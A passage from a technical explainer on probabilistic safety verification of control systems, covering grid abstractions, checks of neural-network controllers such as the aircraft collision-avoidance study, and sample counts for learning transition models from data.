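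Without this selectivity, refining a uniform grid takes a lot of memory. Mathiesen and colleagues analysed a two-variable car-parking problem over 100 steps with grids of 2,500 to 360,000 cells. The average gap between the bounds fell from 0.020 to 0.0014, but memory use grew from 36 megabytes to 59 gigabytes, even with separate tables for each variable.

Refinement conflicts with the decoupled tables, which need a regular grid. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore had to leave out a refinement method that earlier researchers had developed for a three-variable car whose equations came from data.

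### Fewer variables or smaller parts

A *reduced-order model* replaces the original variables with a few combinations of them that reproduce the behaviour of interest. SySCoRe, a tool that Abate and colleagues include in the 2025 competition, does this for the seven-variable building, where only the temperature of one zone has to stay within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. It works as follows:

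1. It finds a system with two variables whose output closely follows the zone temperature.
2. It matches the random noise in the two systems and computes a distance ε and a probability δ. At each step, the two temperatures stay within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ.
3. It divides the small system into cells and requires its temperature to stay in range with a margin of ε.
4. It subtracts the accumulated δ from the resulting probability.

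With nine million cells, the calculation took 71 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes, and the best guaranteed probability was 0.973. For a four-variable version, the distances for the two approximation steps were 0.1 and 0.022 degrees, together about a quarter of the permitted half degree. The larger δ was 0.0054, and the best guarantee was again 0.973. The shortfall from 1 is 0.027, five times the larger δ, which suggests that almost all of it comes from the approximation.

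IntervalMDP.jl gave practically no guarantee for the same temperature requirement, but the comparison is not quite fair. Abate and colleagues mention confusion over which seven-variable equations were correct in the tools' implementations. IntervalMDP.jl also counts the system as unsafe when any of the other six variables leaves its grid.

The reduction works here because the requirement concerns one temperature and the equations are linear. Samari and colleagues explain that the reduction also requires knowing the original model, both to derive the smaller one and to bound the difference between them.

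*Compositional analysis* keeps all the variables but divides the system into parts. The analyst builds a small model of each part, treats the influence of its neighbours as a disturbance, and combines the separate guarantees. In the five-room benchmark, each room's temperature is divided into six intervals, so the full model has 7,776 cells and about 60 million entries per action. A model of one room has 6 × 36 × 6 = 1,296 entries, covering six current cells, 36 combinations of its two neighbours' temperatures, and six next cells.

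The combination is valid only under conditions on how the parts interact. A common one is the *small-gain condition*, which requires errors to shrink as they pass from part to part. With the heating off, the next temperature of a room in this benchmark is 0.378 times its present temperature, plus 0.3 times that of each neighbour, plus a small contribution from outside. A lasting error of one degree in both neighbours therefore causes an error of 0.6/(1 − 0.378) = 0.9646 degrees in the room. This is just below 1, so the condition narrowly holds. Errors can add up around the ring of rooms to as much as 1/(1 − 0.9646), or about 28, times the error of a single room whose neighbours are known exactly.

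Weaker coupling makes the method much more accurate. In the 14-variable test system the coupling is zero, so an analyst could solve one variable on a grid of 1,000 cells and raise the resulting probability to the 14th power. This would take far less computation and be far more accurate than the grid with two cells per variable. Nazeri and colleagues add that the benefit also depends on the size of the parts and on whether the method of combining them supports the requirement.

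### Which of these help with a learned controller?

A neural network usually bases each action on many state variables at once, so it couples parts of the system that would otherwise be separate. More processors and faster solving algorithms help regardless of this coupling.

Decoupled tables remain usable because they depend on the noise and not on the controller. The exact state determines a deterministic network's action, so the noise in the different variables remains independent. A controller that chooses at random between braking and accelerating breaks this independence because each choice affects several variables at once. The mixture model can handle that case by using a separate set of tables for each action.

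The network does remove a further saving in table size. If the next value of a variable depends on only a few others, its table needs rows only for combinations of those few. With ten intervals per variable, the table for a car's next position in the cruise-control problem needs 1,000 rows, because that position depends on the car's present position, speed and acceleration. The controlled car's next acceleration depends on whatever the network reads. The gap and the speeds alone depend on both cars' positions and speeds, so a network that reads them requires a table of at least 10,000 rows. If the network reads all six variables, the table needs the full million.

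Refinement helps to a limited extent. Cells remain uncertain along the boundary where a controller switches from accelerating to braking, and in n dimensions that boundary has n − 1 dimensions. In a grid of one million cells over six variables, with ten intervals per variable, a flat boundary at a fixed value of one variable passes through 100,000 cells. Refining only those cells saves about as much as removing one variable, and their number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

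Reduced-order models fit learned controllers poorly, because the network's output may depend on variables that the reduction discards. Near a switching boundary, a small error in the reduced state can also change the action completely, which makes it hard to keep ε small. Compositional analysis can work if each part of the system has its own controller with few inputs, such as one network per room or per vehicle, but a single network that moves all the joints of a robot can't be divided this way.

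Mathiesen and colleagues analysed one system that included a neural network, but the network modelled the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, not the controller. It had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With four variables and a grid of 192,000 cells, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps averaged 0.004, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 0.76. The bounds may be loose partly because the grid divided a wide range of speeds into only 20 intervals.

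## What does a neural network controller add to the cost?

Before a program can fill in the transition probabilities for a cell, it has to determine which actions the controller takes there. For a rule such as "brake if the gap is under 50 metres", it can do this by checking the edges of the cell. A neural network contains no such readable rule, so the program has to run a separate analysis for every cell, and the time for one analysis can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

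### Which actions are possible in a cell?

For the analysis to be sound, the program needs a list of every action that the network outputs anywhere in the cell. The list can also include actions that the network never outputs there. Running the network at a few points of the cell is not enough to build this list, because the network may output "accelerate" at every corner and "brake" somewhere in the middle.

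Most of the networks that researchers have analysed this way consist of *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the program fixes which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. Checking whether braking gets the highest score anywhere in this cell is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The check becomes harder when neurons are active in one part of the cell and inactive in another, because each of them can double the number of cases.

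For example, suppose a controller adjusts a car's speed only when it is more than 12 km/h away from the set speed. Let x be the actual speed minus the set speed. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x), another computes b = ReLU(−x), and the controller adjusts the speed if a + b − 12 is positive. Consider the cell where x lies between −10 and 10. At most one of the two neurons is nonzero at a time, so a + b equals |x|, which is at most 10 in this cell. Then a + b − 12 is at most −2, and the controller never adjusts the speed there.

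A faster method tracks only the range of each neuron separately. It finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 10, so the score could be as high as 8, and it lists "adjust" as a possible action. But a and b can't both be 10, because the car would have to be too fast and too slow at once.

Bacci and Parker (2020) use a bound that falls between these two methods in computation and accuracy. If the sum entering a neuron ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the example, this gives a ≤ (x + 10)/2 and b ≤ (10 − x)/2. So a + b is at most 10 and the score is at most −2, and the program doesn't need to consider separate cases. In a network with several layers, however, the slack in these bounds adds up, and they are often too loose to prove anything about a large cell.

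If the model includes an action that the network never takes, it also includes transitions that cannot happen. The worst-case calculation uses these transitions whenever they are the most dangerous, as it used the lead driver's option to brake in the three-state chain.

### Why the check can take exponential time

With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, each requiring a linear program. The networks in Bacci and Parker's 2020 experiments have 192 hidden neurons, and 2¹⁹² is about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The number is manageable for small cells, because most neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout the cell. If simple bounds settle all but 12 neurons, at most 4,096 linear programs remain.

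A general shortcut is unlikely to exist. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in one given region leads to an output in another. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution lists each neuron as active or inactive, and a computer can check it by solving one linear program. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

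The amount of computation the check needs also depends on the number of inputs, and therefore on the state dimension if the network reads the whole state. In a network with a single hidden layer, each neuron switches on along a flat boundary. A hundred boundaries can cut a space of two inputs into 5,051 pieces, and a space of six inputs into 1.3 billion. The network is linear on each piece, so a program could examine the pieces one by one, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

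*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggests that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. It proves that deciding whether the output of such a network is ever positive is "W[1]-hard" in the number of inputs. This means that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no algorithm can keep the exponent of the network's size in its running time fixed as inputs are added. For deeper networks, the corresponding problem falls in still harder classes.

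The program runs this check once per cell. If each check takes a millisecond, a million cells take 17 minutes, and the 10¹² cells of a coarse grid over 12 variables take 32 years.

### Splitting boxes until the action is clear

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method avoids laying a grid over the whole state space. It starts from a few boxes of initial states and follows them forward. For each box and each action, it works as follows:

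1. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere.
2. It computes an upper and a lower bound on this output over the box.
3. If both bounds are negative, the network always chooses the action in this box. If both are positive, it never does.
4. Otherwise the program cuts the box in half across its longest side and repeats the bounds for each half, down to a chosen precision.

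For each resulting piece, the program computes a new box that contains every state the system can reach from that piece in one step. The new boxes become states of an MDP, and the program continues from them until it reaches the horizon or a box that touches the unsafe region. It can then split the initial boxes with the worst bounds and rebuild the part of the model that follows from them.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum (two state variables) and a pole balanced on a cart (four). Each action had a 0.2 chance of executing twice. The pendulum's MDP had up to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the cart-pole's had up to about 75,000. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole on a four-core desktop computer.

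Both covered only seven time steps. If the cart-pole analysis started from a single box and the number of boxes grew at a constant rate, reaching 75,000 states would take nearly fivefold growth at each step, and ten steps would need about 8 million states. Following boxes forward therefore makes the number of states grow less with the state dimension, but also makes it grow with the horizon.

### An aircraft collision avoidance system

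*Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) analysed a longer horizon of 40 one-second steps. Its networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do neither when another aircraft approaches. The networks imitate a large lookup table loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. Networks of this kind need about a thousandth of the table's storage.

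The state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advice. The controller has nine possible pieces of advice and uses a separate network for each previous one. Each network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A failure occurs if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when the time runs out. Both aircraft accelerate at random, and after an instruction to climb or descend, the pilot's aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

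The program begins with one cell that covers all the inputs. A verification tool called ReluVal lists the actions possible in the cell, and if there are several, the program splits it, down to a minimum size. To call ReluVal less often, the program first runs the network at the cell's corners. If the actions there differ, it splits the cell at once, only in the directions in which they differ. This method took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with 42 minutes without the corner test and an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid. The corner test works well for four inputs, where a cell has 16 corners, but with 12 inputs a cell has 4,096 corners.

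Determining the network's actions was the smaller part of the work. For each random outcome, the calculation treats every point in a cell as moving to the most dangerous cell that any of them could reach, so coarse cells make the bound too high to be useful even where the network's action is certain. Katz and colleagues therefore also split cells where the risk differed greatly between the cells they might lead to or between the possible actions. The table shows the effect for a simpler version, in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The last column gives the highest bound on the failure probability 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

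| When the program splits a cell | Cells | Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions possible | 340,000 | 2.6 min | 1.0 |
| Also if the next cells differ in risk by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 3.6 min | 1.0 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9.4 min | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| Also if the possible actions differ in risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 1.8 h | 0.0268 |

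Almost all of the improvement came from refining the transitions, which a simple hand-written controller would also have required. Resolving the network's remaining ambiguous actions quadrupled the time and lowered the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have had 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as in the last row.

The full problem took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The initial network analysis took only 11 minutes, although the program also reran ReluVal on cells it later split. The analysis guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.0605 from the worst starting situation and 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight. Estimates from 1,000 simulations per starting point followed the same pattern and were somewhat lower, so the bounds are fairly tight. The bounds hold for the assumed accelerations, which Katz and colleagues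 describe as a conservative model of how aircraft respond. An early run also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

### Replacing the grid with yes-or-no conditions

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, describe states by *predicates* instead of boxes. Predicates are yes-or-no conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, and all states with the same answers count as one abstract state. Twenty conditions give at most about a million abstract states, however many variables the system has. The model stays small only if a few conditions are enough to separate the dangerous behaviour from the rest.

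The program finds the conditions itself. The user supplies a limit on the failure probability, and the program begins with a single condition, whether the state is unsafe. It then repeats these steps:

1. It builds the abstract model. For each possible transition, a solver looks for a real state in which the network chooses the required action and the system moves as the transition describes.
2. It computes the highest failure probability in this model. If that is within the limit, the controller is safe and the program stops.
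3. Otherwise it collects abstract paths to failure, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the limit.
4. It checks whether the real system can follow these paths. If so, the controller is unsafe and the program stops.
5. If not, it adds conditions that rule out the error and starts again.

Step 4 makes the probabilistic problem harder than a yes-or-no safety question. A single path can be false because the system cannot move that way, or because the network would choose a different action somewhere along it. Even if every path is real, the total can be wrong. Suppose two paths have a probability of 0.1 each, but one starts at x = 1 and the other at x = 2. The failure probability from either start is 0.1, so adding the two to get 0.2 would be wrong. The program corrects this by adding a condition that separates the two starts.

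The solver must handle one non-linear constraint per ReLU neuron, the case split described above. The procedure always ends, because the variables are integers within fixed ranges and each round separates at least two states that the model had merged. A second version of the program adjusts the limit step by step and returns lower and upper bounds on the failure probability.

Vinzent and colleagues tested this version on 32 pairs of a planning task and a trained controller. The tasks were stacking blocks that may fall onto the table, sliding tiles that may slip into forbidden positions, and driving a truck that may drop packages. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The researchers set no limit on the number of time steps. With 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each pair, the program narrowed the failure probability to an interval no wider than 0.05 for 16 of the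 32 pairs. For five others, the interval was narrower than 0.3.

None of the 32 results certifies a controller that one would call safe. The lowest upper bound on the failure probability was 0.19, and that controller fails at least 17% of the time. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the failure probability was at least 0.95. Such cases can be easier to analyze, because a few highly probable paths may be enough to prove a controller unsafe, while a proof of safety has to account for every path. In ten of the unfinished cases, including all four with the truck, the program had established only that the failure probability lay between 0.1 and 1.

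Larger networks often took far longer to analyze. For four blocks, one set of controllers took 18 seconds with 16 neurons per layer, 33 seconds with 32, and 7,553 seconds with 64. For six blocks, the time rose from 79 seconds with 16 neurons to 14,227 seconds with 32. The controllers differ in behavior as well as size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size. Some of the time also went into handling probabilities, as the program accumulated more than 10,000 abstract paths in eight cases.

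Vinzent and colleagues also ran five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET. The only case any of them solved within the time and memory limits was one with six blocks, which took Storm 180 seconds and the new method less than 80. These tools don't accept neural networks as input, so Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the tools' modelling languages, with variables for the values of its neurons. They call these encodings straightforward, and a better encoding might have improved the results. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used, avoids the extra variables by running the network outside the model checker, but it would still have to list every reachable state.

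### Controllers that use a camera

Using a camera enlarges the controller's input but not the state dimension. A pendulum has two state variables whether its controller receives the angle and speed as numbers or a picture of the pendulum. With the picture, the input grows from two numbers to thousands. A small 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be about 10¹²³³ possible images. Almost none of them show a pendulum, but there is usually no formula for identifying those that do.

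Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, replace the image-based controller with several small networks that read the state directly. Their method has four main steps:

1. They run the original controller in simulation and record the state and the action at each step.
2. They train small networks to imitate these actions, each for a different region of start states. The training also favours networks whose output changes slowly, because these are easier to analyse.
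3. A verification tool computes all the states that the system can reach with the small networks.
4. They run both controllers from 60 random start states in each region, measure how far apart the two runs drift, and enlarge the reachable set accordingly.

The enlargement in step 4 comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past errors to bound the next one. For 95% confidence, Geng and colleagues take the 58th smallest of the 60 distances. If a region's enlarged set lies inside the goal, they declare the region safe.

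Geng and colleagues tested this method on a pendulum, a car that has to climb a hill, and a cart-pole, with horizons of 20 to 60 steps. It confirmed 79%, 72% and 75% of the regions that simulation suggested were safe. Applying conformal prediction directly to the original controller's runs confirmed only 66%, 47% and 67%. At least 97.9% of the regions the method declared safe were safe in simulation. Each analysis took about six hours. When they added noise to the pendulum's state before generating the image, the confirmed share fell from 79% to 53% at a noise level of 0.1.

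The guarantee is weaker than a sound bound because the distance from step 4 covers a randomly drawn start state with 95% probability, and may not cover the worst start state in the region. The method also still divides the start states into regions. The cart-pole has four variables, and dividing each into five intervals gave 625 regions. Twelve variables with five intervals each would give 244 million regions, which at 60 runs per region would require 14.6 billion runs.

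Another option is to model only the image network's mistakes. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider a car that brakes automatically when a camera-based detector, YOLO11, reports an obstacle. The network affects the simple braking rule only by reporting an obstacle or not, so the model needs just the probability of detection at each distance. They divide the distance into bins, count how often the detector succeeds in each, and compute a confidence interval for the probability. They then widen the interval to allow for changes in the probability within each bin, and use the result in an interval MDP of the whole car.

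Wide bins contain more data, which narrows the confidence interval, but the detection probability varies more within each bin, so the interval has to be widened more to account for this. With 181,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA, the computed range for the chance of avoiding a collision was consistent with test drives at every bin width tested. The car crashed in 330 of the 500 test drives. An older method that used the measured detection rates without intervals never gave a range that contained the true value.

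The result depends on an assumption about how fast the detection probability can change within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate this rate by fitting a smooth curve. The model also assumes that each detection is independent of earlier ones, given the state, but a real detector that misses a car in one frame because of glare will probably miss it in the next. The approach suits controllers that reduce the image to a few categories, but it is hard to apply to a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands.

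### Controllers with memory

A *recurrent* network carries a list of numbers from each step to the next as a summary of its past inputs. Its action depends on this memory, so the memory is part of the closed-loop system's state. If each number's range is divided into ten intervals, a memory of 32 numbers multiplies the number of cells by 10³².

Most combinations of these numbers never occur, because no sequence of inputs produces them. An analysis that includes them will find dangerous actions that the controller never takes. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that computing the exact share of feasible memories that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

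They estimate the share instead. During training, they record which memories occur in which situations, and they train a second network to recognise feasible memories. For a given situation, they then draw random memories, discard those the second network rejects, and count how often the controller chooses a bad action with the rest. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed, as it did for counting failed runs.

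For a robot moving on a 4 × 4 grid with a memory of four numbers, the estimate was 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from a much slower method that took 223 seconds. Without the filter for feasible memories, the estimate was 24%. On a 16 × 16 grid with a memory of 12 numbers, the slower method did not finish in 45 minutes, while the new method took a fraction of a second once the second network was trained. Its estimate was 0.79%, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. The largest memory that Marzari and Marchesini tested had 32 numbers, for robots that work together to push a box on a 20 × 20 grid.

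These percentages describe one decision in one situation and count all feasible memories equally, although some may arise far more often than others, so they are not failure probabilities. To calculate the chance of a collision within 50 steps, an analyst would need to know how likely the robot is to reach each situation with each memory.

### How large are the networks?

The analyses in this section differ in what they establish, but the networks are all small.

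| Analysis | Network | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, cart-pole | 192 hidden neurons | 7 steps, about 30 minutes |
| Katz and colleagues, aircraft | 9 networks of 125 hidden neurons | 40 steps, about 10 days |
| Vinzent and colleagues, planning tasks | 32 to 128 hidden neurons | unlimited steps, half the cases finished in 12 hours |
| Geng and colleagues, small stand-in networks | 40 hidden neurons each | 20 to 60 steps, about 6 hours |
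| Marzari and Marchesini, recurrent networks | memory of 4 to 32 numbers | a single decision, under a second |

Geng and colleagues approximated image-based controllers with 10 to 12 convolutional layers, which are designed for images, and several other layers. They considered these controllers too complex to verify directly, although the tasks are textbook exercises. They add that an image-based controller may have hundreds of layers and thousands of neurons.

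Robot controllers built on language models are larger still. OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. It has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), roughly 800,000 times as many as the 8,800 or so in Bacci and Parker's cart-pole network.

The difficulty of checking a network in a given cell depends on how many of its neurons change phase there, as well as on its number of parameters. A large network can be easier to check in a cell where nearly all its neurons keep the same phase than a small one in a cell that crosses many switching boundaries. Smaller cells make each check easier but increase the number of checks. For a controller with thousands of inputs, cells small enough to keep most neurons in one phase would be far too numerous to list.

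## How much data does it take to learn the model instead?

Without usable equations for a system, an analyst can estimate its transition probabilities from recorded or simulated steps. The table of cells is as large as before, and each entry now takes data to estimate as well as memory to store.

### Counting transitions

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the fraction of visits to one cell that lead to another. If a system visits cell A 1,000 times and moves to cell B on 200 of those visits, the estimate is 0.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent visits bring one estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. Estimating one probability per cell this accurately therefore takes 738 visits to each cell. Three variables with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, which take 738,000 steps, or about 20 hours of driving at ten steps per second. Six variables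 take 738 million steps, or 2.3 years, and 12 variables take 7.4 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 2.3 million years.

A model needs more than one probability per cell. Each row of the table covers all the cells that the system might enter next, and an error of 0.05 in each of them could add up to more than 1. A better target is that for any group of destination cells, the estimated chance of landing somewhere in the group is within e of the true chance. With k possible destinations there are 2ᵏ groups. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them and adding up the chances of error gives the number of visits per cell:

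N ≥ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2e²)

If each variable can only stay in its interval or move to an adjacent one, k is 3ⁿ. The table again uses ten intervals per variable, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence for each cell.

| Variables | Cells | Steps for one probability per cell | Steps for all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 738,000 | 4.3 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 738 million | 100 billion |
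| 12 | 10¹² | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |

These totals allow an error of 0.05 in every step, and the errors can add up. To keep the accumulated error below 0.05 over 50 steps, the analyst has to reduce the error per step to 0.001, which multiplies the numbers in the last column by 2,500.

Being confident in all the cells at once takes much less extra data. With 95% confidence for each of 1,000 cells, up to 50 of the estimates may be outside their tolerance on average. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the cells makes d 0.00005 for each and raises the required visits per cell from 738 to 2,120. For 10¹² cells the number is 6,264, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells.

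All of this assumes that the analyst can start the system in any cell, which requires a simulator. In recorded runs, the controller's behavior affects how often each cell is visited. If a car visits a cell once every 100,000 steps on average, 738 visits take about 74 million steps, or 85 days of driving. The cells just before a collision are usually rare because a competent controller avoids them. If a cell never appears in the data, a sound analysis has to assume the worst possible behavior from that cell.

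More data also can't recover the detail lost within a cell. In the earlier example, the chance of moving to the next cell ranged from 0.136 to 0.341. If the visits cover the cell evenly, counting converges to the average, 0.241, and doesn't reveal the range.

### Learning a distribution in many dimensions

The data needed grows in the same way for *kernel density estimation*, which doesn't use cells. It places a small bump of probability on each data point and adds the bumps up. In his 1986 textbook, *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, Bernard Silverman calculated how many points it takes to estimate the height of a bell-shaped (normal) distribution at its centre with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. With the best width for the bumps, it takes 4 points in one dimension, 2,790 in six and 842,000 in ten. The same calculation gives about 19 million in 12 dimensions.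 Estimating transition probabilities is harder, because the analyst has to learn the whole distribution and how it changes with the starting state.

Another measure of error is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability must move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Suppose the estimate consists of the N data points, each with probability 1/N. In three or more dimensions, its Wasserstein distance from a distribution that fills a cube shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n), a rate that goes back to work by Richard Dudley in 1969. The rate is slow for the same reason that a grid needs so many points, which is that covering the cube at a spacing of a tenth of its side takes 10ⁿ of them. Halving the error takes 2ⁿ times as much data, or 64 times for six variables and 4,096 times for 12.

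These rates apply when the analyst wants the whole distribution and assumes little about its form. Counting failures avoids them, because a failure probability is a single number. Assumptions about the distribution's form also greatly reduce the data needed. If the noise is Gaussian and the same everywhere, its distribution in 12 dimensions depends on only 90 numbers: 12 averages and 78 variances and covariances.

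### Compressing the state before counting

Since the number of cells is the obstacle, one response is to reduce the number of variables and then count. Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, do this for nine learned controllers that operate a cruise control, an engine's fuel injection or a chemical reactor. The method builds its model as follows:

1. It simulates 20,000 runs with random inputs and records the states, the actions and how far each state is from violating the safety requirement.
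2. It applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the combinations of variables along which the data vary most, and keeps three of them.
3. It divides each of the three into ten intervals, which makes 1,000 cells, and rounds each action to a whole number.
4. For each cell and action, it counts the next cells and uses the fractions as the transition probabilities of an MDP.
5. It labels a cell unsafe if even one recorded state in it violates the requirement or comes too close to doing so.
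6. Where the safety margin varies within a cell, it trains a classifier to separate safe states from unsafe ones and rebuilds the model.

The resulting models are small. The model for a reactor controller has 323 states and 2,087 transitions, and the one for a cruise controller has 1,507 states and 23,396 transitions. None of the nine has more than 94,574 transitions. If the cruise-control runs last 50 seconds at ten steps per second, they contain 10 million steps in total, or about 6,600 per state. That average is well above 738, although some states will be visited far more often than others.

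Xie and colleagues tested the labels against the true status of the states in 1,000 randomly sampled runs per model. The labels were right for 86% of the states in the cruise-control models and for more than 99.9% in the other two systems. The researchers suggest that cruise control does worse because its state has more dimensions, so three components and ten intervals may not suit it. Another possible reason is that violations are rare in some of these systems. Random testing of the two fuel controllers found a violation in only 6 of 30 attempts for one and 8 of 30 for the other, so a model that labelled every cell safe would also have scored close to 100%. Correct labels do not show that the transition probabilities are correct.

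Xie and colleagues use the model to monitor the controller while it runs. Every five seconds, the model checker PRISM computes the chance of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps. If that chance exceeds 80%, a traditional controller takes over. The table gives the share of time steps that were safe and the share that met a performance target, such as holding the set speed, averaged over 100 runs. DDPG, SAC and TD3 are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the imitation networks learned to copy a traditional controller.

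| System and controller | Safe, without monitor | Safe, with monitor | On target, without monitor | On target, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, DDPG | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| Cruise, SAC | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 0.854 | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.961 |
| Cruise, imitation 1 | 0.511 | 0.975 | 0.910 | 0.636 |
| Cruise, imitation 2 | 0.531 | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.692 |
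| Fuel, imitation 1 | 0.845 | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.666 |
| Fuel, imitation 2 | 0.786 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.604 |
| Reactor, DDPG | 0.836 | 1 | 0.699 | 1 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 1 | 1 | 0.964 | 1 |

The largest gains provide the least evidence about the model. On its own, the traditional cruise controller is safe in 97.4% of steps and on target in 64.8%. The first imitation network with the monitor has almost the same figures, so the traditional controller was probably in control most of the time. The TD3 result is better evidence. Both safety and performance improved, and performance stayed far above the traditional controller's, so the monitor must have intervened selectively.

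In the two fuel-control cases, the monitor made the system less safe. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the traditional fuel controller, which is safe in only 71.8% of steps. That explains the first case, but in the second, safety fell to 70.0%, lower than with either controller alone. Switching between controllers or chance differences between the runs must have contributed. The fuel model also predicts deviations of more than 10% from the ideal air-fuel mixture, whereas the safety score counts deviations of more than 2%.

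None of these models gives a sound bound on the failure probability. Each entry is a single estimate with no margin for sampling error or for differences within a cell, and a transition that never occurred in the 20,000 runs gets probability zero.

Compression adds an error that more data would not remove. If it drops some of the system's variables, such as the accelerations in cruise control, the compressed system may no longer be a Markov chain. Principal component analysis tends to keep the gap between the cars and drop the acceleration unless the analyst rescales the variables, because the gap varies by tens of metres and the acceleration by only a few metres per second squared.

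Suppose that on half of the visits to a cell, the car ahead has started to brake and will continue for three steps. The gap then shrinks three times in a row with probability 0.5. The estimate from counts is a 0.5 chance that the gap shrinks in each step. If the same holds in the next two cells, the chain's probability of three in a row is 0.5³, or 0.125. The model understates the danger by a factor of four because it doesn't account for braking that lasts several steps.

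An unsound model can still guide a search for failures, because a simulation of the full system confirms or rejects every candidate. Xie and colleagues used their model this way on 16 combinations of controller and requirement, and the guided search did best on 13. For the TD3 cruise controller and the safe-distance requirement, it found a violation in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for the established search tool Breach and 10 for random testing.

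### Finite models with a proven error

In *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2022) aim to bound the difference between a data-driven model and the real system. One of their methods counts transitions to estimate a table of transition probabilities and puts an interval around each estimate. The confidence has to cover the whole table, so they add up the chances of error for all its entries.

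They calculate the number of samples from Chebyshev's inequality, which gives 1/(4de²) per entry, where e is the allowed error and d is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With 1,000 cells the table has a million entries, so 95% confidence in the whole table requires d = 5 × 10⁻⁸. For an error of 0.05, they therefore need 2 billion steps from each cell. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 3,501, so nearly all of the 2 billion comes from the choice of inequality.

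The tolerance, e, is a harder problem. Their bound on how far the intervals can shift the final probability is 2 × steps × e × cells. With 1,000 cells and only five steps, keeping the shift below 0.05 requires e = 0.000005, and even with Hoeffding's inequality that takes 350 billion sampled steps from each cell. Lavaei and colleagues acknowledge that tight intervals may need large amounts of data. As an alternative, they assume a form for the noise, such as a Gaussian, and estimate its parameters. They used 100,000 data points for a jet engine compressor with two state variables, but they give no bound on the error in the estimated parameters.

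They also bound the distance between the real system and the finite model without knowing the equations. They look for a function S of a real state and a model state that is at least α times their squared distance, and whose expected value grows by at most ψ per step. If S starts at S₀, the chance that the two drift more than ε apart within T steps is at most

(S₀ + ψT) / (αε²)

The program checks these conditions at randomly sampled states. To cover the states in between, it relies on a known limit L on how fast the quantities in the conditions can change. The number of samples grows in proportion to (L/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and m is the margin by which the conditions must hold at the sampled states. For the compressor, L was 9.39 and m was 0.04, so each additional variable would multiply the number of samples by about 235. Two variables took 553,559 sampled states. Each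 state requires 783 random draws of the noise for each of 21 inputs, or about 9 billion simulated steps in total. With the same constants, six variables would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ sampled states.

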